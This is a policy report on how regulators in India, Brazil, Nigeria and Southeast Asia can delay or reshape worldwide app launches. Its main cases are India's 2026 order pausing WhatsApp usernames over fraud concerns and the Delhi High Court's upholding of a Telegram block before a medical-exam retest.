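# Emerging-market regulators as a check on global AI product launches

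## The regulators, their powers and how an app launches worldwide

On 1 July 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, not to release a new username feature in India until the government had finished examining the risk of fraud. WhatsApp was introducing the feature worldwide. The notice raises the question of whether regulators in large emerging markets can delay or reshape features that technology companies release worldwide at the same time, and under what legal powers.

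The question applies to AI because assistants such as ChatGPT spread in the same way, and because some are built into apps people already have on their phones. Much of the evidence, though, concerns messaging and payments, and it applies to AI launches only to the extent that the same authorities hold the same powers over both, which is not always the case. Bhattacharya (2026), in *India’s tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent*, reported some experts' warning that giving in to India may encourage copycat demands from other governments.

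### The size of the markets

WhatsApp had more than 3 billion monthly users in 2025, as Akintaro reported in *WhatsApp crosses 3 billion monthly users* (2025). India is its biggest market, with more than 500 million users according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online, so roughly one WhatsApp user in six lives there. Brazil has over 150 million, according to a count by its competition authority, CADE, that appears in Commissioner Gomes's ruling, *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (2026). *Digital 2026*, a survey-based report by We Are Social, found that nine in ten Indonesians use WhatsApp each month. A year later it was still the app that Indonesians opened most often, as Jumali reported in *WhatsApp Paling Sering Dibuka, TikTok Lebih Lama Digunakan* (2026).

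OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users worldwide. India has the most weekly users. OpenAI put the Indian total above 100 million in February 2026, and its India head said in November that the audience had doubled since January. He gave no January figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the new total. Brazil is among ChatGPT's three largest markets, and users there send about 215 million messages a day, according to OpenAI (2026). In a mid-2025 survey, 49.1% of Brazilian internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, compared with 48.4% in Malaysia and 42.4% in the Philippines, according to PhilSTAR L!fe's *Pinoys among top ChatGPT users in the world* (2025). Santika's *Indonesia Among Top 15 Countries with Highest ChatGPT Users in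 2025* (2026) ranks Indonesia in the top 15 on a similar measure.

Users of Meta AI, Meta's own assistant, are harder to count by country. It has been built into WhatsApp since October 2024, so its potential audience in Brazil is roughly WhatsApp's audience there.

These figures don't show how many users Nigeria has. OpenAI describes African countries as catching up in use per head, but its announcement gives no Nigerian total, and Meta's 3 billion is a worldwide figure. The argument that Nigeria's user numbers give it leverage therefore relies on its population of well over 200 million and on guesswork, unlike the same argument about India.

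### The authorities

In India, MeitY oversees online platforms. The Department of Telecommunications licenses the phone networks and has had its own cyber-security rules since 2024. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, decides who may run a payment system.

In Brazil, CADE handles competition, the central bank handles payments, and the data-protection authority, ANPD, handles personal data. ANPD's first dealings with WhatsApp were mild. ANPD (2021) wrote to the company asking it to explain its new terms of service, citing its general powers under the data-protection law. Brazil's electoral court has recently joined these regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI filed its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) with the court, explaining how ChatGPT's operations in Brazil limit risks to the integrity of elections.

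In Nigeria the main regulator is the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, whose consumer-harm powers let it act against products that deceive, defraud or injure users. In Southeast Asia it is usually a communications ministry or a commission close to one. Indonesia's communications ministry asked Meta for an explanation in August 2026 after a wave of mistaken WhatsApp suspensions, according to CNN Indonesia's *Meta Buka Suara Soal Peretasan dan Suspend Massal Akun WhatsApp* (2026).

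Few of these bodies exist to approve software. Each has authority over something else (fraud, competition, money, personal data, elections) and can act on a new feature only by describing it as a problem of that kind. A central bank clearly has authority over a chatbot that moves money, but a chatbot that gives bad advice may fall outside the authority of all of them.

### Five kinds of power

**Conditions on safe harbour.** The WhatsApp notice relied on this power. Safe harbour protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post or send, as long as the platform meets set duties. Indian law gives this protection to intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content, including messaging apps. PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* lists the duties, which include taking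 down content on a court or government order and helping law enforcement. The largest social platforms must also appoint a chief compliance officer and two other officers, all living in India. The government has since amended these rules, but platforms must still meet set duties to keep their protection.

A platform that neglects its duties loses its legal protection, and victims or prosecutors can then pursue it over frauds its users commit, so the arrangement works without MeitY punishing anyone. The ministry addressed its notice to WhatsApp's compliance officer in India. According to The Pioneer's *Govt seeks pause on WhatsApp usernames* (2026), the notice cites the duties on impersonation and misleading messages and the criminal provisions on identity theft and cheating by personation.

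The threat puts pressure on a company within days. MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to reply. The loss would come much later, when a court hearing a case about particular content decided that the platform had not met its obligations. High courts can also review the rules, and petitioners have challenged the 2021 rules in several of them.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objects that no provision lets the government clear or block a messaging feature before its release. This looks right based on PRS Legislative Research's description of the rules, which cover content, complaints, staff and cooperation with the police but do not require platforms to ask permission for new features. Even so, an objection from the ministry can have nearly the same effect as a pre-launch approval requirement. PRS warned that platforms may over-comply with vague content rules because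 their immunity depends on compliance, and they have the same incentive when the ministry objects to a feature.

A **blocking power** lets an authority make networks cut off a site, an app or a piece of content. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act allows blocking on grounds such as national security and public order, and officials can use it within hours in an emergency. A committee under the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, reviews the orders afterwards. Companies can also go to court, but the messaging app Telegram challenged a temporary block in June 2026 and lost. Indonesia's communications ministry can have a service cut off for failing to register or for leaving prohibited content up, and its decisions can be challenged in the administrative courts.

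In Brazil, judges have issued the best-known orders. They blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016, and higher courts lifted each block within about a day. The Supreme Court's 2024 block on X lasted more than a month.

Blocking is the fastest and crudest of the five powers. It cannot remove usernames while leaving the rest of WhatsApp running, because the network operator sees only the app's traffic. If India's government blocked WhatsApp, it would cut off 500 million of its own people to stop one feature, so the threat of a block becomes less believable as an app becomes more popular.

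An interim order is a binding order to stop conduct while a regulator investigates it. It can cover as little as one contract clause, so it suits a product launch much better than a block does.

Brazil's competition law allows an interim order when there is evidence or well-founded concern that the conduct may do harm that is hard to repair, or may make the final decision useless. In practice, the competition authority, CADE, considers whether an infringement is plausible and whether waiting is dangerous. Gomes describes a dispute over WhatsApp terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of its business service. Two chatbot companies complained on 21 November 2025. CADE's investigators issued the order on 12 January 2026, three days before the terms were due to take effect, with a fine of R$250,000 for each day of disobedience. The order came 52 days after the complaint, which is quick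 for a competition authority.

Meta appealed to CADE's own tribunal and also went to a federal court, which suspended the order in January. A judge revoked the suspension about six weeks later, on 3 March, and the tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day, according to CADE. Gomes's office found that CADE had granted such orders in 26 of the 80 proceedings where someone had asked for one.

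One of the tribunal's reasons was that the order merely kept things as they were before the new terms, so Meta suffered no serious harm. A regulator that acts before a feature launches can nearly always make this argument. Once people are using the feature, keeping things as they are means keeping the feature, so the argument starts to favour the company.

**Payment licences.** A company needs the Reserve Bank's authorisation before it can run a payment system in India, so any delay in approval holds up the launch. The law sets the bank a target of six months per application. Rejected applicants can appeal to the central government. Brazil's central bank also authorises payment services and can stop one that has already started.

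AI companies have mostly stayed outside this system because a chatbot that only talks needs no licence, but that is changing. OpenAI's India head told the Indian press in November 2026 to expect announcements about payments and UPI, the country's instant-payment network. If an assistant pays bills, the Reserve Bank has authority over it that MeitY lacks.

**Fines** are the slowest of these powers. Nigeria's consumer commission investigated Meta for about three years before imposing a penalty in 2024, and companies can prolong the process by appealing its decisions to a specialist tribunal and then to the Court of Appeal. A fine comes too late to stop a launch, because the product is years old by then. But it can come with an order to change the product, and it can make the company more careful about its next launch. CADE's daily fine is different because it enforces an interim order. At R$250,000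 a day, a year of defiance would cost about R$91 million, a small sum for Meta.

### How a global launch proceeds

Companies rarely launch a feature everywhere at once. They usually use a phased rollout, releasing it to users in stages, often country by country.

A launch starts with an announcement, sometimes months ahead. WhatsApp announced usernames in June 2026 and let people reserve a name, while a spokesperson said the feature was not yet live and would roll out slowly later in the year. For a regulator without pre-launch approval, this is the best moment to step in, because no user loses anything. But the regulator depends on the company to announce the feature publicly. MeitY said in its notice that WhatsApp's public announcements had prompted it to act, and the ministry would have had no such opening if the feature had appeared unannounced.

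Testing follows the announcement or overlaps with it. The company gives the feature to a small group and watches for faults. In November 2026, for example, WhatsApp was testing a companion to usernames that lets people choose who sees their phone number, as Asmardika reported in *WhatsApp Uji Coba Fitur Privasi Baru, Pengguna Bisa Tentukan Visibilitas Nomor Teleponnya* (2026). Regulators seldom act at this stage because the feature has few users and there is little harm to point to.

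The company then widens the release. Often it has already included the code in an ordinary app update, and the code stays inactive until the company turns it on from its own servers for one group of users after another. A regulator's request to wait can therefore disrupt the launch very little, because engineers can leave that country off the list and continue the release in the others.

Companies leave a country off the list by geofencing, which means using the phone prefix, app-store region or network address to switch a feature on or off by country. This can be as simple as the terms in the Brazilian dispute, where WhatsApp barred AI providers from its business service but made an exception for users whose phone numbers have an Italian country code. Phone prefixes suit a messaging app because every account has a number. A web chatbot may have only the network address, which a user can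 disguise with a virtual private network, so country restrictions on an AI assistant are easier to evade.

Messaging rules can affect users abroad in a different way, because conversations cross borders and a username is useful only if other people can see it. If WhatsApp turns off usernames for Indian accounts, it still has to decide what happens when someone abroad with a username messages an Indian user. A ministry concerned about fraud would presumably want the message to show the sender's phone number, in which case the Indian rule would change the product for the foreign sender too.

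After the launch, a regulator can still issue interim orders, block the feature and impose fines, and it can now cite victims and complaints. But by then users have formed habits and businesses may have built on the feature, so removing it is politically harder than stopping it in June would have been.

### Four outcomes

When a regulator does intervene with some success, the result is one of four.

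- **Delay.** The company holds the feature back in the country and may later release it unchanged. WhatsApp's response in July 2026 is an example: it assured the Indian government that usernames would wait until the consultations ended, according to IANS's *WhatsApp keeps 'username feature' launch on hold* (2026).
- **Redesign in one country.** The company changes the product there and leaves it alone elsewhere. The Italian exception is a case of this, made in contract terms and not in code.
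- **Redesign everywhere.** The company makes the change for all its users. WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages began in India and later went worldwide. This is the strongest form of spillover, the effect of one country's order on the product, or on regulators, in other countries.
- **Withdrawal.** The company removes the feature, or leaves the country altogether. An exit threat, a company's statement that it will leave if it must obey a rule, does not count until the company acts on it, and a block does not count either, since there the state does the removing.

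They are not always easy to tell apart. A delay with no end date is hard to distinguish from a withdrawal, and a delayed feature can come back redesigned. A company may also launch as planned and send the regulator a letter of explanation.

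## WhatsApp usernames in India, 2026

Five months after MeitY's notice, WhatsApp users in India still seem to have no working usernames, and the government does not seem to have published the rules it said were coming. NDTV's *Centre Reviews WhatsApp, Telegram Replies On Username, Uniform Rules Likely* reported in mid-July that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, expected a notification within 20 days, which would have meant early August. ANI's *Government Reviews Messaging Platforms' Username Feature Plans* (2026) quoted an unnamed government source who was less definite on 13 July and gave no date. No outlet appears to have reported a notification since. Indian newspapers followed the dispute closely and would probably have noticed a published rule, but MeitY could have settled the matter in private letters.

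WhatsApp has begun launching usernames outside India. Twilio (2026), whose software connects businesses to WhatsApp, told customers that Meta was releasing usernames in waves from 7 July, with more countries to follow. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app, reported in *WhatsApp is gradually rolling out the full username feature* that a very small group of people had active names by mid-July. MacRumors also covered the rollout in *WhatsApp Begins Rolling Out New Username Feature* (2026). The feature was still off in India when a reviewer checked a reserved name for Smartprix's *Reserved WhatsApp Usernames Are Going Live For Some Users*.

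Klaviyo's *About WhatsApp usernames*, a help page from a marketing-software company, says Meta expected usernames to reach all users in September. Meta seems to have missed that date. 360dialog's *WhatsApp Usernames for Business*, which relies on WhatsApp's help pages as of 29 October, still describes a country-by-country release that may not have reached everyone. The most direct later statement about India comes from a weak source, Whapi.Cloud's *India halts WhatsApp usernames over fraud and fake brands*, an undated post by a company that sells WhatsApp tools. It says the feature is still off for numbers with India's +91 prefix.

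Outsiders can't easily tell how much of India's wait the ministry caused. Meta does not tell its business partners in advance which countries come next, according to 360dialog's *[alpha] Usernames* (2026), a guide for developers. If Meta had always planned to launch in India late so it could check for faults in smaller markets first, the notice may have caused very little delay so far.

### How usernames work

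WhatsApp opened username reservations on 29 June 2026. Owners can't use a reserved name until Meta activates the feature in their country. Meta's *It's Time to Reserve Your WhatsApp Username* (2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to join the chat for a child's soccer team without giving strangers a phone number. Usernames are optional, and anyone who deletes one goes back to showing their number.

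The naming rules matter for the dispute over impersonation. A name must have 3 to 35 characters and can use only English letters, digits, full stops and underscores, according to Meta's developer page *Business-scoped user IDs* (2026). WhatsApp treats capital and lowercase letters as the same but counts full stops and underscores, so three different people could hold "myid", "my.id" and "my_id". A name cannot end in a web domain ending such as ".gov" or ".in".

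A username hides the owner's phone number only from people who do not already know it. Existing chats still show the number, and WhatsApp posts a message in them when a contact adopts or changes a username. Registering an account still requires a phone number, so WhatsApp knows which number belongs to each username, even when a message's recipient does not.

WhatsApp has no username directory and does not suggest names, so a stranger has to type the exact username. The owner can add a username key, a four-digit code that a new contact must also enter. WABetaInfo lists several cases where WhatsApp does not require the key, such as when the sender shares a group with the owner or already has the owner's phone number saved.

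Meta built defences against fraud into the feature. *The WhatsApp Username Saga* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, says Meta reserved names for public figures, government bodies and verified Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that unknown senders trigger a warning label. WhatsApp also limits how many new people an account can contact and blocks repeated attempts to guess a username, according to the Reuters story in GDN Online. A Meta spokesperson told News Arena India that the company would ban accounts or revoke usernames where it found impersonation or scams.

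### The notice of 1 July

MeitY sent its notice two days after reservations opened. It has not published the text, so the public knows the contents only through newspapers that obtained a copy.

The ministry asked WhatsApp for documents, an explanation within three days, and reasons why it should not take regulatory action, according to Aaj News' *India asks WhatsApp to hold 'usernames' rollout pending consultations* (2026). WhatsApp had to hold back usernames until consultation had ended "to the satisfaction of the Government", as quoted by The Pioneer. Press accounts mention no deadline for the consultation and no test that WhatsApp would have to pass, so the ministry alone could decide how long the delay lasted.

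MeitY alleged that usernames created two dangers. Criminals could approach victims without showing a phone number, which the ministry thought would increase phishing and digital arrest scams, in which callers pose as police or officials and keep victims on a call until they pay. Criminals could also choose usernames that closely resemble the names of real people, banks or government agencies. The ministry introduced its prediction about fraud with the words "it is felt", and newspapers that saw the notice report no figures to support it. S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, repeated the point two days later, according to HDFC Sky's *Username Feature Carries Serious Risks of Cybercrime*, a PTI news agency story.

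The ministry cited six provisions of the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules made under it.

| Provision | What it covers | Possible link to usernames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 79 of the Act | Protects a platform from liability for users' content if it observes due diligence | Releasing a feature that helps fraudsters might fall short of due diligence |
| Section 66C of the Act | Makes it a crime to misuse another person's password, signature or other unique identifier | A fraudster might take over or copy someone's username |
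| Section 66D of the Act | Makes it a crime to cheat by personation using a computer or phone | A caller might pose as a police officer behind an official-looking name |
| Rule 3(1)(b) | Requires reasonable efforts against impersonation and against messages that mislead people about their origin | A lookalike name misleads the recipient about who is writing |
| Rule 3(2) | Requires platforms to receive and handle complaints | Victims of impersonation need someone to complain to |
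| Rule 4 | Sets extra duties for the largest platforms, including identifying a message's first sender when lawfully ordered | Unclear, since WhatsApp still knows the number behind each username |

Rule 3(1)(b) fits the ministry's complaint best, but only the half about impersonation. It describes the kind of case in which an account uses a name very close to a bank's to message that bank's customers. Someone who writes under an invented nickname withholds a phone number but doesn't mislead anyone about the message's origin.

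### Replies, more notices and a promised rule

WhatsApp did not contest the direction, and Meta promised to wait. Meta also met ministry officials and got three more days to reply, IANS reported on 6 July.

By then MeitY had widened the inquiry to two other messaging apps, Telegram and Signal. It sent them notices on the evening of 2 July, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's statement in The Wire's *Signal Inclusion Sharpest Sign of What It's Really About* (2026), though News Arena India dates the notices to 3 July. Telegram has had usernames since 2014 and Signal since 2024, as Sahdev's opinion piece *The username wars* (2026) pointed out. The ministry therefore had no launch to hold back and asked the two apps to explain a feature their Indian users already had. The foundation took Signal's inclusion as the clearest sign that the ministry's real target was privacy. Another possible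 reason is consistency, since questioning only WhatsApp would have favoured its rivals.

The first company to change a live product was Zoho, an Indian software company that runs the messaging app Arattai. It said it would switch off Arattai's usernames. Its co-founder Sridhar Vembu did not say whether the government had asked for this, according to Outlook Business' *After Govt Flags WhatsApp, Zoho's Arattai Makes a User Privacy Change* (2026). NDTV later listed Zoho among the companies that had replied to government notices, so it may have received one. Either way, users of a small domestic app lost a feature because of a letter MeitY had addressed to a much larger foreign competitor.

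Telegram replied to its notice on 9 July. WhatsApp's reply reached the ministry at about the same time. Neither company seems to have published its reply.

On 11 July the government shifted to considering common standards for all messaging platforms instead of deciding on each one separately, and officials promised to consult first, according to IANS's *Govt mulls common standards for messaging platforms after WhatsApp username row* (2026). Gupta (2026), in *MeitY plans common rules for messaging apps as it opposes WhatsApp usernames*, described the same plan and noted that the ministry was still examining replies from WhatsApp and Telegram. Vaishnaw's 20-day timeline, which came shortly afterwards, left very little time to draft a rule for every messaging app in the country and hold a real consultation, so it is not surprising that nothing appeared in August.

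### Whether the ministry may stop a feature

The Internet Freedom Foundation asked MeitY to name the legal basis for its direction and, in a statement carried by The Wire, argued that none of the provisions the ministry cited supplies one. Section 79 only sets the terms of safe harbour and gives the government no say over what a platform builds. Sections 66C and 66D define criminal offences, which courts try, and apply to the person who steals an identity, while WhatsApp only makes a tool that person might misuse. Rules 3 and 4 deal with diligence and complaints. Section 69A, India's blocking power, covers specific pieces of information and follows a set procedure.

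The foundation also argued by analogy that, because fraudsters use SIM cards in almost every online fraud, MeitY's reasoning would let the government tell a phone company to stop selling them. The analogy works well for the criminal provisions. It works less well for Section 79, because phone companies hold licences and the state already regulates in detail how they sell SIM cards, including whose identity they must check.

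SFLC.in, a legal-services group that works on digital rights, reached the same legal conclusion. In its *Statement on MeitY's Notice to WhatsApp to Halt Rollout of Username Feature* (2026), it called the worries about fraud justified but still urged MeitY to withdraw the notice. Takshashila Institution also observed that the government's blocking powers apply to content after it appears and give no control over features before release. These groups all tend to be wary of state control of the internet, but the legal reading does not depend on that, and no one seems to have published a detailed defence of the ministry's power.

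MeitY's best argument rests on the term "due diligence". Neither the Act nor the rules list everything a careful platform must do. The ministry could argue that a company that releases a feature after a specific warning about fraud has not been careful, and say that it will tell a court so when a victim sues. The ministry is free to give that warning, but its notice went further by directing WhatsApp not to proceed. Section 79 requires platforms to follow guidelines that the government may "prescribe", and the Act defines prescribing as making rules, so a letter to one company's compliance officer does not qualify.

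The threat behind the letter is also weaker than it sounds. Even if WhatsApp lost safe harbour, a victim would still have to show that the company was liable under some other law for a stranger's fraud, which would be difficult. The risk to WhatsApp is a large number of such cases, including police complaints that name its Indian staff.

Some of the ministry's conduct suggests that it knew its legal position was weak. According to NDTV, a legal team was reviewing the companies' replies in mid-July, nearly two weeks after the ministry had told WhatsApp to stop, to see whether there had been violations and which clauses, if any, could support action. Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Weighs Common Rules for Usernames Across Messaging Apps* (2026) reports that officials were also assessing whether existing law was enough to regulate usernames at all. One official reportedly conceded that the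 ministry wanted common standards so that such decisions would have legal backing. That remark doesn't amount to a confession, since common rules would also treat competitors alike, but a ministry sure of its powers under Section 79 would not have needed to look for more.

MeitY had tried something similar in March 2024, when it told platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested AI models. It dropped the requirement within a fortnight. The foundation considers the WhatsApp notice worse because it named a single company, set a three-day deadline and barred the launch outright. It also worries that if a letter can stop usernames, one could also stop a browser from turning on a privacy setting by default or a payments app from adding a new way to log in. The foundation calls this a "licence raj for software features", after the system of permits that controlled much of Indian industry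 until the 1990s.

Formal rules would solve part of the problem. If the government amended the IT Rules to make messaging apps show a sender's phone number to anyone the sender contacted for the first time, every app would have the same published duty, and an app that ignored it would risk its safe harbour. Platforms could plan for the rule and challenge it. A rule requiring MeitY's approval for each new feature would be much harder to defend, because the Act contains nothing like an approval scheme and rules cannot go beyond their parent Act.

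Indian courts have enforced that limit. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment that had set up a government fact-checking unit under the same rules. A challenge to Rule 4(2), the duty to identify a message's first sender, is pending in the Delhi High Court. The foundation objects that MeitY invoked this contested rule against a feature designed to share fewer identifiers.

The government might also turn to telecom law. On 23 June, about a week before the notice, it issued authorisation rules under the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which defines telecommunication as sending messages by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. Sahdev reports that lawyers have warned this is broad enough to include messaging apps if the government chooses, and suspects that the username notices were a test of how far the new law could reach. There is no direct evidence for this,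 and MeitY relied on the IT Act throughout. But telecom law would give the state a more natural basis for controlling how people identify themselves on a network, and the Department of Telecommunications had already used its own cyber-security rules to order messaging apps to tie accounts to a live SIM card.

No court seems to have ruled on the July notice, because WhatsApp obeyed it. Telegram had just lost a case against a temporary block. A company that thinks the ministry has no power to stop a feature can win that argument only by launching the feature or suing. For WhatsApp, either would have meant open conflict with the government of its largest market over a feature it had not planned to finish releasing until later in the year.

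### Whether hidden numbers make fraud worse

India lost more than 228 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024, according to a telecom ministry figure in *WhatsApp's biggest market is becoming its toughest test*, a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. The country recorded nearly 102,000 cybercrime cases that year, 18% more than in 2023, according to Whapi.Cloud, which credits the count to the BBC. That is more than 2 million rupees a case, far too high for a typical fraud, so most of the money was probably lost in incidents that never became police cases. Both figures are nearly two years old.

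These figures cover every kind of online fraud and don't separate out fraud on messaging apps, let alone on apps that hide phone numbers. But fraud reached this level in 2024 even though WhatsApp displayed every sender's number throughout the year.

The closest thing to evidence for the ministry's position is a home ministry report on Telegram from June 2026, which Reuters reviewed. The report flagged the use of Telegram in cyber fraud and warned that tools for hiding numbers made users harder to identify. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether hidden numbers lead to more fraud or only to fraud that takes longer to solve. Telegram also differs from WhatsApp in other ways that might attract criminals, such as its very large public channels.

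India's authorities could run a better test by comparing fraud complaints per user across apps, since the complaints they receive often name the app involved. They could also compare complaints about Signal before and after it introduced usernames in 2024, although Signal may have too few Indian users to show much. No such comparison seems to be public, and the ministry did not wait for one.

Without data, the argument rests on how a fraud would work. A criminal could buy a list of Indian phone numbers, open a WhatsApp account, adopt a username and write to people on the list. The missing directory and the exact-name rule would not prevent this, because the criminal does not need to know anyone's username. Nor would the username key, because WhatsApp does not ask for it when the sender has saved the recipient's number. By Meta's own description, people who get a first message from someone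 with a username no longer see the sender's number. The main protections left are the warning label, the limit on new contacts and whatever WhatsApp does after a complaint. Most of the privacy safeguards Meta advertised protect username owners from strangers, whereas MeitY was worried about the people strangers write to.

That person loses some useful clues. A foreign prefix on a message supposedly from the Delhi police strongly suggests that something is wrong. People can also search for a number online, look it up in a caller-ID app or pass it to their phone company. A username provides none of these clues, and one that looks official may reassure people.

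Outlook Business (2026) argues that mistaken identity does more harm in a messaging app than on a social network. Fact-checkers and other users can correct a false public post, but nobody else sees a message in a private chat, and the result can be a digital arrest scam or an investment fraud. In Britain, the consumer group Which? also warned its readers in *WhatsApp usernames* about ways that scammers might exploit the feature.

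Lookalike names are the more concrete danger. *WhatsApp Usernames and the 3-Billion-User Impersonation Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that within days of 29 June testers had reserved names resembling those of Indian public figures and government institutions. A company blog is weak evidence, but the naming rules make the claim believable. Since adding a full stop or underscore creates a new name, WhatsApp would have to reserve dozens of variants to protect one bank. Meta's technical page mentions internal checks that a name must pass but doesn't explain what they look for.

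However, a visible phone number is weaker evidence of identity than the ministry implied. Scammers abroad have exploited the fact that messaging accounts keep running without the original SIM card in the phone, as the Department of Telecommunications (2025) itself complained when it issued its SIM order. A message from an Indian number could therefore come from another country. If the order works, a number will become better evidence of who is writing, and recipients will lose more information when senders hide it.

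WhatsApp holds the phone number behind every username, and police, unlike victims, can ask for it. Sahdev is right that a username is only a label that the company's servers match to an account. But a request takes time, and in a digital arrest scam the money may be gone within hours.

There is also a serious case that usernames reduce fraud. SFLC.in points out that a mobile number in India connects to a person's bank, government services, social media and shopping accounts, so sharing it exposes people to spam calls and scams. *WhatsApp finally gets usernames*, from the US-based Freedom of the Press Foundation, calls the need to share a number a meaningful privacy trade-off in an app that otherwise encrypts messages by default. Sahdev gives the example of a woman who wants to message a stranger on a marketplace without giving him a number he can call at midnight. Usernames may matter most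 in large groups, where anyone who joins can currently collect the members' numbers and so get the lists that fraudsters need.

This benefit would come slowly. Criminals already have a great many Indian phone numbers, and would keep them even if the owners adopted usernames. Usernames help only the people who adopt them, and mainly with contacts they make afterwards, while the danger to recipients would start as soon as the feature launched. So the ministry's concern about the first months seems reasonable in substance.

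### SFLC.in's middle course

SFLC.in did not want MeitY to block the feature or WhatsApp to release it as it stood. It asked the company to publish a policy explaining how it reserves names for public institutions, businesses and public figures, and how it will detect and handle names that closely resemble them. Meta already reserves names and promises to revoke abusive ones, but outsiders cannot check how well this works. A published policy would give the ministry something specific to accept or reject.

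The group's most practical proposal is a message request. When someone makes first contact through a username, the recipient would have to accept before the sender could send links, media or APK files, which criminals use to install malicious apps on Android phones. This would hinder phishing, which usually needs a link or a file. It would do less against digital arrest scams, which depend on talking to the victim. People with usernames can also place calls, so WhatsApp would have to block those too until the recipient agreed. The restriction would also need to cover senders who have a username but reach the victim through a phone number, and SFLC.in's wording leaves it unclear whether it does.

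SFLC.in also wanted WhatsApp to explain how it would handle complaints quickly, and whether usernames would let Meta link or profile accounts across WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. The second request is unrelated to fraud and reflects a suspicion that a privacy feature that invites people to claim their Instagram name might also help Meta combine its data about them.

Meta could easily restore one of the lost clues, the sender's country. Businesses that receive a message from someone with a hidden number already get an identifier that begins with a two-letter country code, such as "US" or "BR". WhatsApp could show ordinary users the same code beside an unfamiliar username. A message from an account calling itself "Delhi police" would then show the country where the sender's number is registered, without revealing the number. This would not expose a criminal using an Indian number from abroad,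 a gap that the telecom department's SIM order is meant to close. MeitY has not said publicly whether this or any of SFLC.in's safeguards would satisfy it.

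## India's block on Telegram and its SIM rule for messaging apps

MeitY ordered a week-long block on Telegram across India two weeks before it asked WhatsApp to hold back usernames. It also told Telegram to turn off message editing for more than a week. The Department of Telecommunications had already directed WhatsApp, Telegram and six other apps to stop working on any phone that lacks the account's SIM card. Both orders affected features that Indians were already using and had a clearer legal basis than the username notice. Neither order concerned AI, but the Delhi High Court's reasons for upholding the Telegram block would apply to almost any software.

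### The Telegram block

About 2.2 million people sit NEET-UG, India's yearly entrance exam for medical colleges. The National Testing Agency, which runs it, cancelled the 3 May 2026 exam after allegations that the paper had leaked, according to News On AIR's *Delhi High Court upholds government's decision to restrict Telegram before NEET-UG retest* (2026). The agency set a retest for 21 June.

Fraudsters on Telegram then offered to sell the new paper. A government committee found that channels with names such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET" charged from a few thousand to several hundred thousand rupees. Justice Tejas Karia reproduced the committee's findings in *Telegram FZ LLC v. Union of India* (2026), the Delhi High Court's judgment on the block. MeitY met Telegram on 3 June and later sent it about 1,300 links, and the company said it had disabled 900 of them. The testing agency complained that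 the sellers kept backup channels ready and moved subscribers to them whenever Telegram closed a channel.

On 16 June MeitY's secretary signed an emergency order under Section 69A. It required Telegram, internet providers and app stores to cut off access within an hour and keep it off until 22 June, the day after the exam. It also required Telegram to disable message editing until 30 June. The review committee heard the company on 17 June, and the ministry confirmed the order the next day.

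Network tests that volunteers ran for OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, show that the block was real but uneven (Xynou and Filastò, 2026, *India blocked Telegram during exams*). Test failures jumped on 16 June. Some providers gave out false addresses for Telegram's website, while others dropped the connection.

One network, Reliance Communications, seems to have gone further. Kentik, a network-analysis company that Xynou and Filastò cite, concluded that Reliance had probably announced false routes for Telegram's traffic on purpose, and that these leaked abroad by accident. As a result, an order about an Indian exam briefly cut off Telegram users in several other countries, where MeitY had no authority, although many international carriers limited the damage by rejecting the false routes.

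### Whether Section 69A reaches a whole platform

Telegram argued in court that Section 69A lets the government block specific "information" but not an entire service. The Internet Freedom Foundation made a similar argument in July when it objected to the username notice.

Karia rejected that argument. The Information Technology Act defines information to include text, images, sound and "codes, computer programmes, software and data bases". An app is a computer program, so he saw no reason to exclude it. He added that limiting the section to accounts, posts and files would narrow it unduly and might make it pointless.

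The second reason is weak. As SabrangIndia's *The telegram NEET case and the expansion of platform-level censorship in India* points out, the government had for years used the section mainly against web addresses, accounts and posts, so the section would still have had many uses under a narrow reading. The argument from the definition is stronger, and it fits the government's use of the same section in 2020 to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps.

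Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers the ruling defensible on the statute's text but objects that the judge supplied no limiting principle. That seems right, because if an app counts as information because it is software, so does a web browser or an AI chatbot. *Don't Shoot the Messenger*, an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, also describes the judgment as a significant expansion of the section.

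For now, the law in Delhi does not limit Section 69A to specific pieces of information. The section still limits the ministry because ordinary fraud is not among its permitted grounds. The government avoided this limit by treating exam fraud as a threat to public order, citing the unrest that followed the cancelled exam and warning of more. It would struggle to make the same argument about phishing from a misleading username.

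The ruling also came from a single judge sitting during the court's vacation, and a larger bench or the Supreme Court could overrule it. Telegram doesn't seem to have appealed. The block was due to end three days after the judgment, so an appeal would have done little for its users.

### Whether the block was proportionate

Karia applied a test that the Supreme Court set out in 2020 in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about the internet shutdown in Kashmir. Under that test, the government must have a legitimate aim and use the least restrictive measure that would achieve it.

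Telegram has about 150 million users in India. At the hearing on 18 June, the Delhi High Court judge sounded doubtful about the block. The Wire's *Delhi HC Upholds Telegram Ban* (2026) reports that he asked the government's lawyers, "Can you block someone else's right to protect somebody else?" The next day he ruled for the government on every part of the legal test.

His main reason was that narrower measures had failed. Telegram lets a channel reach very large audiences and lets automated accounts spread material. Users can hide behind usernames, and a closed channel can reappear under another name with much the same subscribers. He also relied on the end dates, which he took as a sign that the government had tailored the measures to the exam.

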